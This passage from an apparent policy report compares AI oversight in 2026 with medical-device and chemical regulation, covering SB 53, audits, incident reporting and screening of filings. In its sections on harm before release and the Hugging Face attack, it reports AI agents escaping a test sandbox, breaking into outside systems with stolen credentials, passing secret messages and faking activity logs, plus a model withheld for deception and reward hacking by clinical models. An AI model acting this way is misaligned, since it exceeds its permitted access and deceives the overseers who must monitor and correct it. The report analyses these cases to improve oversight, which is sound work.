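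The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace them, while Anthropic would keep them unless Congress passed something at least as strong. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before the center was ready, neither level of government would be checking the models.

Google has suggested an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on open models, saying these models increase competition and help people defend their systems.

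### Five developers instead of thousands

A regulator that deals with five companies can know each of them well. No company can hide a bad product among 1,600 filings, and the regulator could examine every model, so it has little need to select them at random. Khan suggests that at this scale, government testing might be both faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Because there are so few companies, the tester also depends on each of them. The FDA would be little affected if one device maker stopped cooperating, but the center would lose access to about a fifth of the field if one frontier developer withdrew from the voluntary agreements. The center also relies on developers to learn how the newest models work. OpenAI's plan would have the center develop its methods with the companies it measures, which Khan considers a quick way to close the gap in expertise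 but not the only one. The government could hire the experts and obtain the access itself.

### Tests that run by themselves and go out of date

Unlike reviewers of a bone screw, testers of an AI model can make many copies of it and test them all in a short time, at the cost of the computing. Most of the expense is in building the tests. IFP's plan for a fully equipped center budgets $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. A rise in releases would therefore cause fewer problems than it would at the FDA or the EPA, provided the existing tests worked on the new models.

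Adding computers doesn't speed up every test. To find out whether a model helps a novice plan a dangerous experiment, researchers may need to recruit participants and watch them work, comparing those who have the model with those who don't. The center is drafting guidance on these "uplift" studies, according to NIST. A proper study would be hard to fit into 30 days unless the testers had everything ready before the model arrived.

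IFP expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for the capabilities that matter most. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one. Models can also cheat, which the center has written about in its research blog. An agent that finds the answers online will score high without having the skill. Each new kind of tool or scaffolding may also require more work, because a setup that brought out the best in last year's model may hold this year's back.

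The center could be overloaded even at a steady 30 releases a year if every generation of models required new tests. The EPA fell behind even as filings declined, because each filing took more work.

### Harm before release

An AI model can do harm before customers get it, while its developer is still testing it or when the developer's own staff use it. Testing before release rests on the assumption that the danger begins with customers, which is roughly true of an artificial hip. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that in a separate incident in May they broke into a German website and used it to leave messages for one another. Anthropic has also confirmed that its agents broke into outside systems during tests.

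A 30-day review at the end of development would have come too late for accidents of this kind. The order's framework can apply somewhat earlier because a developer may ask about a model still in development, but the developer chooses when to ask. The center has also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. A rule tied to internal use would cover more of the risk, but it would create much more work because a company may run many experimental versions for each one it sells.

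Once a model is on sale, the remedy depends on where it runs. The June order showed that a company can take a hosted model offline quickly, much faster than surgeons could replace 93,000 hips. Fast withdrawal limits the harm from an attack but doesn't reverse it, since an attacker needs only a few hours with a model to steal data or write a program that keeps working after the model is withdrawn.

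### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

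The company found the problem with its own tests and bore the cost of the delay. Government testers might have missed it, because the order's benchmark measures cyber capability, and a model can be deceptive without being unusually good at hacking. A developer has months with a model and can examine how it was trained, while the government has at most 30 days. These are reasons to leave much of the testing to the developer.

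OpenAI's decision to cancel a release is weaker support for leaving such decisions to the company. Outsiders learn more easily about a release that a company cancels than about doubts it overrides. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its previous models and, Irwin reported, had left some of its employees "deeply concerned." The company may have had sound reasons to treat the two models differently, but in both cases it set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results.

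## AI safety frameworks, attestations and incident reports

An AI developer in California still sets its own safety standard, but since January 2026 it has had to publish and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws cover so few companies that one or two officials could read nearly all the documents required. The exception is incident reports, because their number depends on how much people use AI and on what the law counts as an incident.

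### What California developers must publish and file

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Most of its duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, such as how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon.

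The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. It therefore serves as an attestation, a formal statement that the company has a framework and follows it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

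A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or lies about following it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. By the earlier calculation for false declarations, a single fine of this size deters only violations that bring small gains, even if the state catches every one, so the law relies heavily on developers' concern for their reputations.

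SB 53 does not require any official to read the frameworks or model reports, and it doesn't explicitly require anyone to review the quarterly summaries. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but the law sets no deadline for either review and no staffing level. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains the filing duties, which suggests that the office treats them as part of its cybersecurity work. Michael Chen, who worked with Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the office, so at least one person there has studied the law closely.

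### New York, Illinois and the European Union

All three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold as California but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an annual audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028.

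The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following the voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, the developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the European AI Office, and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

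The EU and California also differ in who sees the documents. In the EU, the AI Office gets the full framework and model reports, while the public gets summaries only where they help to assess or reduce a serious risk. In California, the public can read both documents, apart from redactions, but no official is required to read them.

Khan points out that the state laws and the EU Code do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer whose model causes serious harm may therefore have to write several reports on the same incident, each with its own deadline. Cal OES may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

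### Which filings would pile up first

Frameworks and audits increase with the number of developers, model reports with the number of releases, and incident reports with how much the models are used. The table assumes five large developers and the earlier estimate of 30 releases a year.

| Document | Grows with | Rough number a year | Who must review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developers | 5, plus revisions | No official in California |
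| Annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Developers | 5 | An independent auditor examines the company |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Developers | 20 | Cal OES receives it; SB 53 states no duty to review it |
| Model report | Releases | 30 | No official in California |
| Incident report | Use, and the legal definition | From none to thousands | Cal OES, if a developer sent it |

At 40 hours each, the 60 documents above the last row would take one official 2,400 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Even at 156 releases a year, the model reports would need only about three people. Checking the documents' accuracy is much harder. An official who doubted a test result would have to repeat the test, which requires the same access, expertise and computing as government testing before release.

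Incident reports have no such natural limit. Suppose that developers' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) perform 10 million tasks a day, and that one task in a million leads to unauthorized access to somebody's computer. A law requiring a report of every such event would produce 3,650 reports a year. If each took 40 hours to review, they would occupy about 70 full-time reviewers. If use doubled and the error rate stayed the same, the number of reports would double. Members of the public can also file, so one well-publicized failure could produce thousands of reports.

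### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

California has avoided such a flood because its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the best-known AI accident of 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so it turned off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated network. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it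 to the test.

Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that other agents were secretly using, and that 700 joined the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Most of the definition depends on physical injury or catastrophic harm. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior."

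KQED reads that exception as covering OpenAI's test, but the wording is unclear. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Even if officials accepted that the exception did not apply, they could have concluded that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes.

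The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, which the law did not require under the state's reading. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but nobody knows how many other developers have had incidents and not disclosed them.

Several parties have pressed for a wider definition. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations would require more kinds of incident to be reported and let the state order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor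 of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Fifty such reports a year would take one reviewer about 2,000 hours, so California could widen the definition considerably before it needed a large staff. Deciding how far to widen it is harder. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident. She expects a similar dispute over AI, and warns that the definition will determine whether reports capture real events or collapse "into noise or nothing."

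If an agency defines reportable incidents broadly but has too few staff to read the reports, they could pile up by the thousand, as chemical risk reports did at the EPA. Wider reporting would also miss many incidents involving open models, because developers can't see how people use a model on their own computers.

### Two allegations against OpenAI

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the model was the first OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with this rating. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without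 these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

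Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. Encode has a stake in how the law works, since California Legislature's *SB 53* lists it as one of the bill's sponsors. OpenAI may have intended its reading all along, but it published that reading only when it released the model, so outsiders had no chance to question it before the model was on the market.

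SB 53 protects a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers what a company says about its compliance, but not its separate duty to follow its framework. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company might therefore have violated the law even if it sincerely believed it was complying.

The second allegation depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI said in its new Frontier Governance Framework that it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project checked the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and found none of the 12 ratings the framework requires, four for each model, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s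 AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical," the highest level. But the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control, which the Hugging Face attack had just shown to be a danger. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance, and described the older framework as the foundation of its work and the newer one as explaining how its practices match legal requirements.

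That reply may mean that OpenAI regards the newer document as a guide to its existing rules and the older one as the rules it must follow. The law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so the outcome could depend on which document is treated as that framework. It could also depend on how a court counts violations, since OpenAI would face at most $3 million in fines for three incomplete reports but up to $12 million for 12 missing ratings.

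The state's response to such complaints is hard to follow. The attorney general's office said in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability program that month and was also investigating sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot. He later announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Prosecutors have good reasons to keep inquiries confidential, but outsiders can't tell whether a complaint is being carefully investigated or hasn't been read.

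In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She promised a comprehensive package of new bills at an October hearing on the law's results (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

### Accurate statements that tell readers little

Both allegations were possible because OpenAI had made fairly specific promises. A company that promised only to "apply safeguards appropriate to the risk" would be much harder to accuse of a violation. SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since each specific promise adds another way to violate the law. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that the law prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. They need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic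 risks.

Customers and researchers may push companies to write detailed frameworks, because a vague one is embarrassing next to a competitor's detailed one. Some detail also helps a company's staff know what to do. But these pressures are weakest on the promises that would be most expensive to keep, such as a promise to delay a profitable release.

Text copied from one model report to the next can also become uninformative. The sentence "outside experts have tested our models for help with biological weapons" remains true after a new release even if the experts tested only the previous model. Some repetition is sensible because two versions may differ very little, but readers need to know which results are new. A developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough to need a new report, much as a device maker judges whether a modified device needs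 a new 510(k).

A report can also be accurate but leave out the most important results. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For example, a full account of how a model found a software flaw could help attackers use it. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, but it need not file that text with the state. Khan considers similar exceptions in OpenAI's proposed federal law broad enough to cover almost anything. She suggests filing an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions.

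Finally, a company can change its framework before releasing a model that would violate it. If the framework forbids releasing models above a certain risk level, the company can raise that level and then truthfully state that the model complies. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the model might be released before the new rule is published. It is unclear whether a company could lawfully rely on a rule it had not yet published, because the law also requires it to follow a published framework.

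Some revisions are necessary because tests improve and old thresholds turn out to be too strict or too loose. But developers have also relaxed important promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. These revisions would not show up in a study that checked each company only against its current framework, and a company could score better on such a study by promising less.

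### Audits against a company's own framework

SB 53 does not require audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. Several developers have also agreed to them under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

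The Accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors could therefore agree on the scope of their work before they know the standards, though the gap matters little if they spend January learning how each company works.

Six audits a year is a small number, but Khan finds that a pool of qualified auditors hardly exists. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again. Standard remedies include rotating auditors regularly and having someone else choose them. California has begun to prepare for outside review with two new laws. AB 1405 will create a state registry of AI auditors, and an early version of the bill included minimum standards for them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations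 that assess the safety of AI systems.

The terms of access can limit even a capable and independent reviewer. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its runaway agents. Their report covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their findings on the agents are valuable, and OpenAI had no legal duty to give them access. But an audit requirement that let companies set such terms could leave out the most important questions.

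An audit may also check whether a company followed its framework without checking whether the framework's tests are adequate. Suppose a framework promises that the company will ask each model 20 questions about dangerous viruses and hold back any model that answers more than 15 correctly. The auditor confirms that the company asked all 20 questions and released the model after it answered 12 correctly. The company passes the audit, even if 20 questions are far too few to reveal what the model knows. Khan makes a related objection to the audits in OpenAI's federal plan, which would test whether a developer followed its own framework but would not examine whether its reports were complete or its redactions justified.

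A successful audit could then make a weak framework look stronger than it is. Critics therefore want the government to set at least some of the rules. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to start a formal process for setting standards and hold companies to those standards. California's November recommendations call for baseline standards set by the state, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

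Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see a danger in acting too early as well as too late. AI changes so quickly that a premature standard could lock in ineffective rules, and they value SB 53 partly because it produces evidence for better rules. The risk of lock-in is a good argument against fixing, say, the score at which a model becomes too dangerous, but a weaker one against requiring all developers to report the same basic facts. Common reporting would make their frameworks easier to compare without deciding which is best.

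A compliance audit is also useful in itself. An auditor who compared OpenAI's new framework with its model reports would have noticed the missing tiers. Auditors can also check things no outsider can see, such as whether the company ran a test before the release date.

### What publication lets outsiders check

Supporters of disclosure argue that published documents let researchers, journalists and competitors look for problems that officials miss, at no cost to the state. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no access to OpenAI's systems, read a few public documents and found ratings missing from three successive releases. Khan calls the transparency rules the part of OpenAI's plan closest to ready, because developers already publish such documents.

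This works well for omissions and contradictions, which are visible on the page, but poorly for tests that a company did badly or described selectively. Employees are more likely to know about those problems than a hurried official reading the published report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But if the safety team is small, even an anonymous report may reveal who wrote it.

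Outsiders also can't sue over a breach of a framework. If the attorney general doesn't act on their findings, they can only embarrass the company. That may be enough to deter a developer whose business customers read its safety reports, but OpenAI's second alleged breach came after months of publicity about the first.

The public can check even less about incidents, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out the companies' names. The Hugging Face attack will probably not be in the summary, because Cal OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report it.

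## Choosing which filings to examine

An agency that can review only 200 of 1,600 filings prevents more harm if it chooses those 200 well. It can choose them in several ways, but companies will learn which filings get a close look, and some will change what they write.

### Risk tiers

The method that takes regulators the least work is to sort whole types of product by risk before anyone files. The FDA does this with its device classes, and the EU does it with its tonnage bands for chemicals. Officials sort each type once, and its tier then largely decides how much evidence a maker must provide and whether anyone reviews it.

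In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA described finer tiers it is considering for devices that use generative AI, which can accept almost any question and answer it in many ways. The agency would rate each software function on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble would rank lower than one that tells the patient to go to an emergency room. Programs that act with no clinician supervising them would be at the highest level of independence.

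When a tier depends on a quantity, companies can stay just below the threshold. Two affiliates that each make 60 tonnes of a chemical may have to submit less data than one company that makes 120 tonnes. An AI developer could stop training a model just before it reaches California's computing threshold.

When a tier depends on a product's purpose, a company can understate that purpose. Arnold & Porter point out that a medical chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. Its stated purpose could then fit a low tier even though its behavior fits a high one. Officials can prevent this by testing what the product does before they assign a tier, but testing uses some of the time that tiers are supposed to save.

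### Small changes and similar products

Many laws require a new filing only when a company changes its product enough to matter, and the company usually judges that itself. If the rule compares each version only with the one before it, the company can avoid filing by splitting a large change into several small ones. Suppose a maker must file again if an update lowers its software's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Five updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would take the accuracy from 95% to 87.5% without a filing. If the rule instead compared each version with the one the regulator last reviewed, the second update would require a filing, because the total loss would be 3 points.

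Agencies can also review similar filings as a group, as ECHA does with related chemicals. Suppose the agency sorts the 1,600 filings, 32 of which are hazardous, into 160 groups of ten and reviews one from each group. It will find all 32 hazardous filings if the members of a group always share the same hazard, but about three if the hazards are scattered at random.

Grouping filings works only to the extent that the products in them are similar, and officials judge similarity from descriptions the companies write. A company with an unusual product therefore has a reason to make it sound ordinary. The agency can protect itself by choosing to examine the filing in each group whose product is most likely to cause harm.

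Grouping is safer when the products share a part. The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of a master file for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other companies use to build devices. The model's developer would submit confidential information once, and each device maker would refer to that file. Reviewers would still have to examine what each device did with the model.

### What a screen finds

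An automated screen scores every filing and sends the suspicious ones to a reviewer. If the agency chose its 200 filings at random, it would find about 4 of the 32 hazardous ones. If it used a screen that catches 90% of hazardous filings and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the screen would flag about 29 hazardous filings and 157 harmless ones. The agency could review all 186 with the same staff, so it would find about 29 hazardous filings.

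Companies may then learn to word their filings so that the screen doesn't flag them. They can see which filings pass without questions, and consultants can sell them the wording. If the screen now catches only half of the hazardous filings, the agency finds 16. This is still four times as many as random choice would find, so the screen may still be well worth using. But the agency may not notice that the screen is missing more hazardous filings, because the number of flagged filings falls only from 186 to 173, and officials could easily take that for an improvement in what companies submit.

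| How the agency uses its 200 reviews | Filings flagged | Hazards found, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 4 |
| Screen works as designed | 186 | 29 |
| Companies have learned to write around the screen | 173 | 16 |
| Screen wrongly flags 20% of harmless filings instead of 10% | 342 | 17 |
| Screen works as designed, but the agency keeps 71 reviews for random audits | 186 | 20 |

False alarms can do as much damage as missed hazards. If the screen wrongly flags 20% of harmless filings, it flags 342 filings in all, and the agency has time to examine only 200. A rise in filings has a similar effect. With 3,200 filings and the same share of hazards, the original screen would flag 371, and the agency would find about 31 of the 64 hazards.

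AI makes it easier to word a filing so that it passes a screen, because a company can generate many versions and keep the one that scores best. Something similar happens when developers train medical AI models against a grading rubric. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites measured cases of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. It also cites evidence that AI graders from different model families make some of the same mistakes, though research on both points is at an early stage. A second AI screen might therefore add little. Two screens that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but close to 10% if they missed mostly the same ones.

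### AI tools for reviewers

The FDA gave its staff a generative AI tool called Elsa in June 2025. The agency was already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and to pick high-priority inspection targets, according to Reuters' *US FDA launches AI tool to reduce time taken for scientific reviews* (2025). Of these two uses, only picking inspection targets is a form of screening, because summarizing protocols just helps reviewers read faster.

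FDA staff took up Elsa quickly. Late in 2025 the agency said that more than 70% of them had used it, with some of the highest use in the device center, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The agency also invited staff to build AI agents. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and said it had combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform. Hogan Lovells reports that FDA officials said Elsa now "sits on top of our data." A reviewer might be able to use it to find every earlier device with the same battery fault, a search few people would have time to do by hand.

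The 70% figure measures how many people have tried Elsa, not whether it improves their decisions. The average review time for a 510(k) barely changed in fiscal 2025, the year Elsa arrived. That doesn't show whether Elsa helps either, because reviewers finished many of that year's filings before they had the tool and often decide just before a deadline.

A better test would be to run the tool on old filings whose outcomes are known. The FDA could then publish the share of bad filings the tool flagged and the share of good ones it flagged by mistake, the two numbers on which the screening example depends. It would need to repeat the test whenever the tool changed. The pace of further changes is uncertain after high-level turnover at the agency, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

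Some researchers are looking for guarantees that would hold despite such changes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for an AI system that evaluates one study after another while its method keeps changing. The system can support an action, such as declaring one drug equivalent to another, decline to support it, or leave the case to a human expert. The theory limits how often the system supports an action it should not. For a regulator's screen, the corresponding error would be passing a hazardous filing. But a system could meet such a limit by leaving most hard cases to people, which could recreate the backlog it was supposed to reduce.

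### Random audits

An agency that reviews only flagged filings never learns what its screen misses. It can find out by fully reviewing a random sample of the filings that passed. In the example, the working screen passes 1,414 filings. Auditing 5% of these takes 71 reviews and leaves 129 for flagged filings, so the agency finds about 20 hazards instead of 29.

These audits use a lot of resources and provide information slowly. If companies have learned to word their filings to get past the screen, 16 hazardous filings pass each year, and the audits have about a 55% chance of finding at least one. Over three years the agency would expect to find two or three, compared with about one every six years if the screen still worked. A smaller audit would use fewer resources but might take a decade to reveal the problem. ECHA's targeted checks can't measure this.

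The audits can also deter companies. If the agency audits a share *r* of filings, a company that submits *n* of them faces at least one audit with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If an agency audits a random 5% of filings, the chance that it audits at least one of a company's filings is 5% for a company with one filing, 23% for a company with five and 64% for a company with 20. The chance that it catches a false filing is lower. If two of the 20 filings are false, the chance that it audits at least one of them is just under 10%.

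An agency that audits few filings can still deter cheating if one failed audit leads it to examine the company's other filings. Suppose the agency audits 5% of filings at random, each false filing earns a company $1 million, and the fine for each one caught is $5 million. A company with 20 false filings has a 64% chance of at least one audit, but its expected fine is only $5 million, well below the $20 million it gains. If one failed audit leads the agency to examine the other 19 filings, the company has a 64% chance of being fined $100 million. Its expected fine is then $64 million, more than three times its gain.

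Random audits work best on repeat filers when the agency responds to one bad result by examining the company's other filings. It could also take away the company's right to certify its own products, which matters more to a company that plans to file again soon. Both measures have to cover affiliates, or a company could avoid them by setting up a new subsidiary for each filing. The agency has to choose which filings to audit after they arrive, so that no company can take extra care only with the ones it knows will be audited.

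A company that files once has no other filings to lose. By the earlier calculation, a 5% audit rate would deter it only with a fine of more than 20 times the gain, which it might be unable to pay. The agency could audit first-time filers more often. At a 25% audit rate, a fine of five times the gain would be enough.

An agency can also sample its own work. Under its draft agreement with device makers, the FDA would check a sample of its letters each year to see whether reviewers had stated the basis for the deficiencies they raised. It would use ISO 2859-1, an international standard that factories use to decide from a sample whether to accept a batch of goods. An agency could use the same method to see how often a second reviewer reached a different decision.

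### Approving software updates in advance

Makers of devices that use AI can retrain them often, so the rule that an important change needs a new filing could produce many filings. The number of these devices that the FDA has authorized rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. If a maker significantly changed one device four times a year and each change needed its own 510(k), five years of updates would take reviewers about 2,080 hours at the present average per filing, or one employee's working year. The maker might delay improvements to avoid the filings, but an AI model that never changes can also endanger patients, according to *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024).

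Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorize a device together with a predetermined change control plan. The maker may then make the planned changes without filing again. The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

According to the 2024 text, the maker uses the plan to list the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess their risks separately and together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and must authorize it, so a plan can't take effect just because the agency is late. If the maker and the FDA can't agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorized.

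One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan describes how the maker will collect the data and keep the test cases away from the people who train the model. It also limits how far sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, may fall below the original device's. If the retrained version passes, the maker updates the label, informs users, records the results and releases the new version. If it fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

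The retrained software might also be able to predict instability before it begins. A maker needs a new authorization to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

Other examples in the guidance show when a company with a plan must still file again. The maker of software that analyzes skin lesions may extend it to two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but must file again before using a heat-sensing camera or offering a version directly to patients. The maker of software that recommends ventilator settings planned to retrain it for a particular group of patients, but then had to judge the results against a different reference standard. It must also file again because it did not follow the agreed test, even though the plan included the change.

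Two rules limit gradual decline. The maker should test each new version against both the original and the version just before it. Another company that uses the device as a predicate has to compare its product with the version the FDA authorized, not one the maker later changed under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate once it has gone through its own 510(k), so long chains of predicates like those behind artificial hips can still form, but the FDA will have reviewed each link.

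The main weakness is that the FDA doesn't see each update before it reaches patients. The maker keeps the test results on file, and an inspector can ask for them. When the maker submits a filing for some other change, it summarizes the earlier updates, but the agency does not intend to judge again whether they were adequate. A plan therefore moves work from reviewers to inspectors. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it, but only if someone discovers the departure. Random audits of update records would suit this arrangement well, because a company that updates often gives the agency many chances to catch a departure.

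Companies could also try to write plans broad enough to cover almost anything, so the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Another problem arises when a maker uses the same test cases for ten versions. Its developers gradually learn what those cases contain, and the scores rise without any real improvement. The guidance lists this among the questions a plan may need to answer.

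Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on patients whose data was not used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The case shows that a company can follow a change plan, but not how many others would follow theirs as carefully.

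Generative AI makes these plans harder to write. Its answers vary, so companies often use a second AI model to grade them and keep the changes that the grader prefers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that the FDA's guidance sets no accuracy standard for such graders, and proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change that an AI grader selected. Many of these devices also depend on another company's foundation model, which may change even when the device maker has planned no changes. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and considers options ranging from keeping internal records to getting authorization first.

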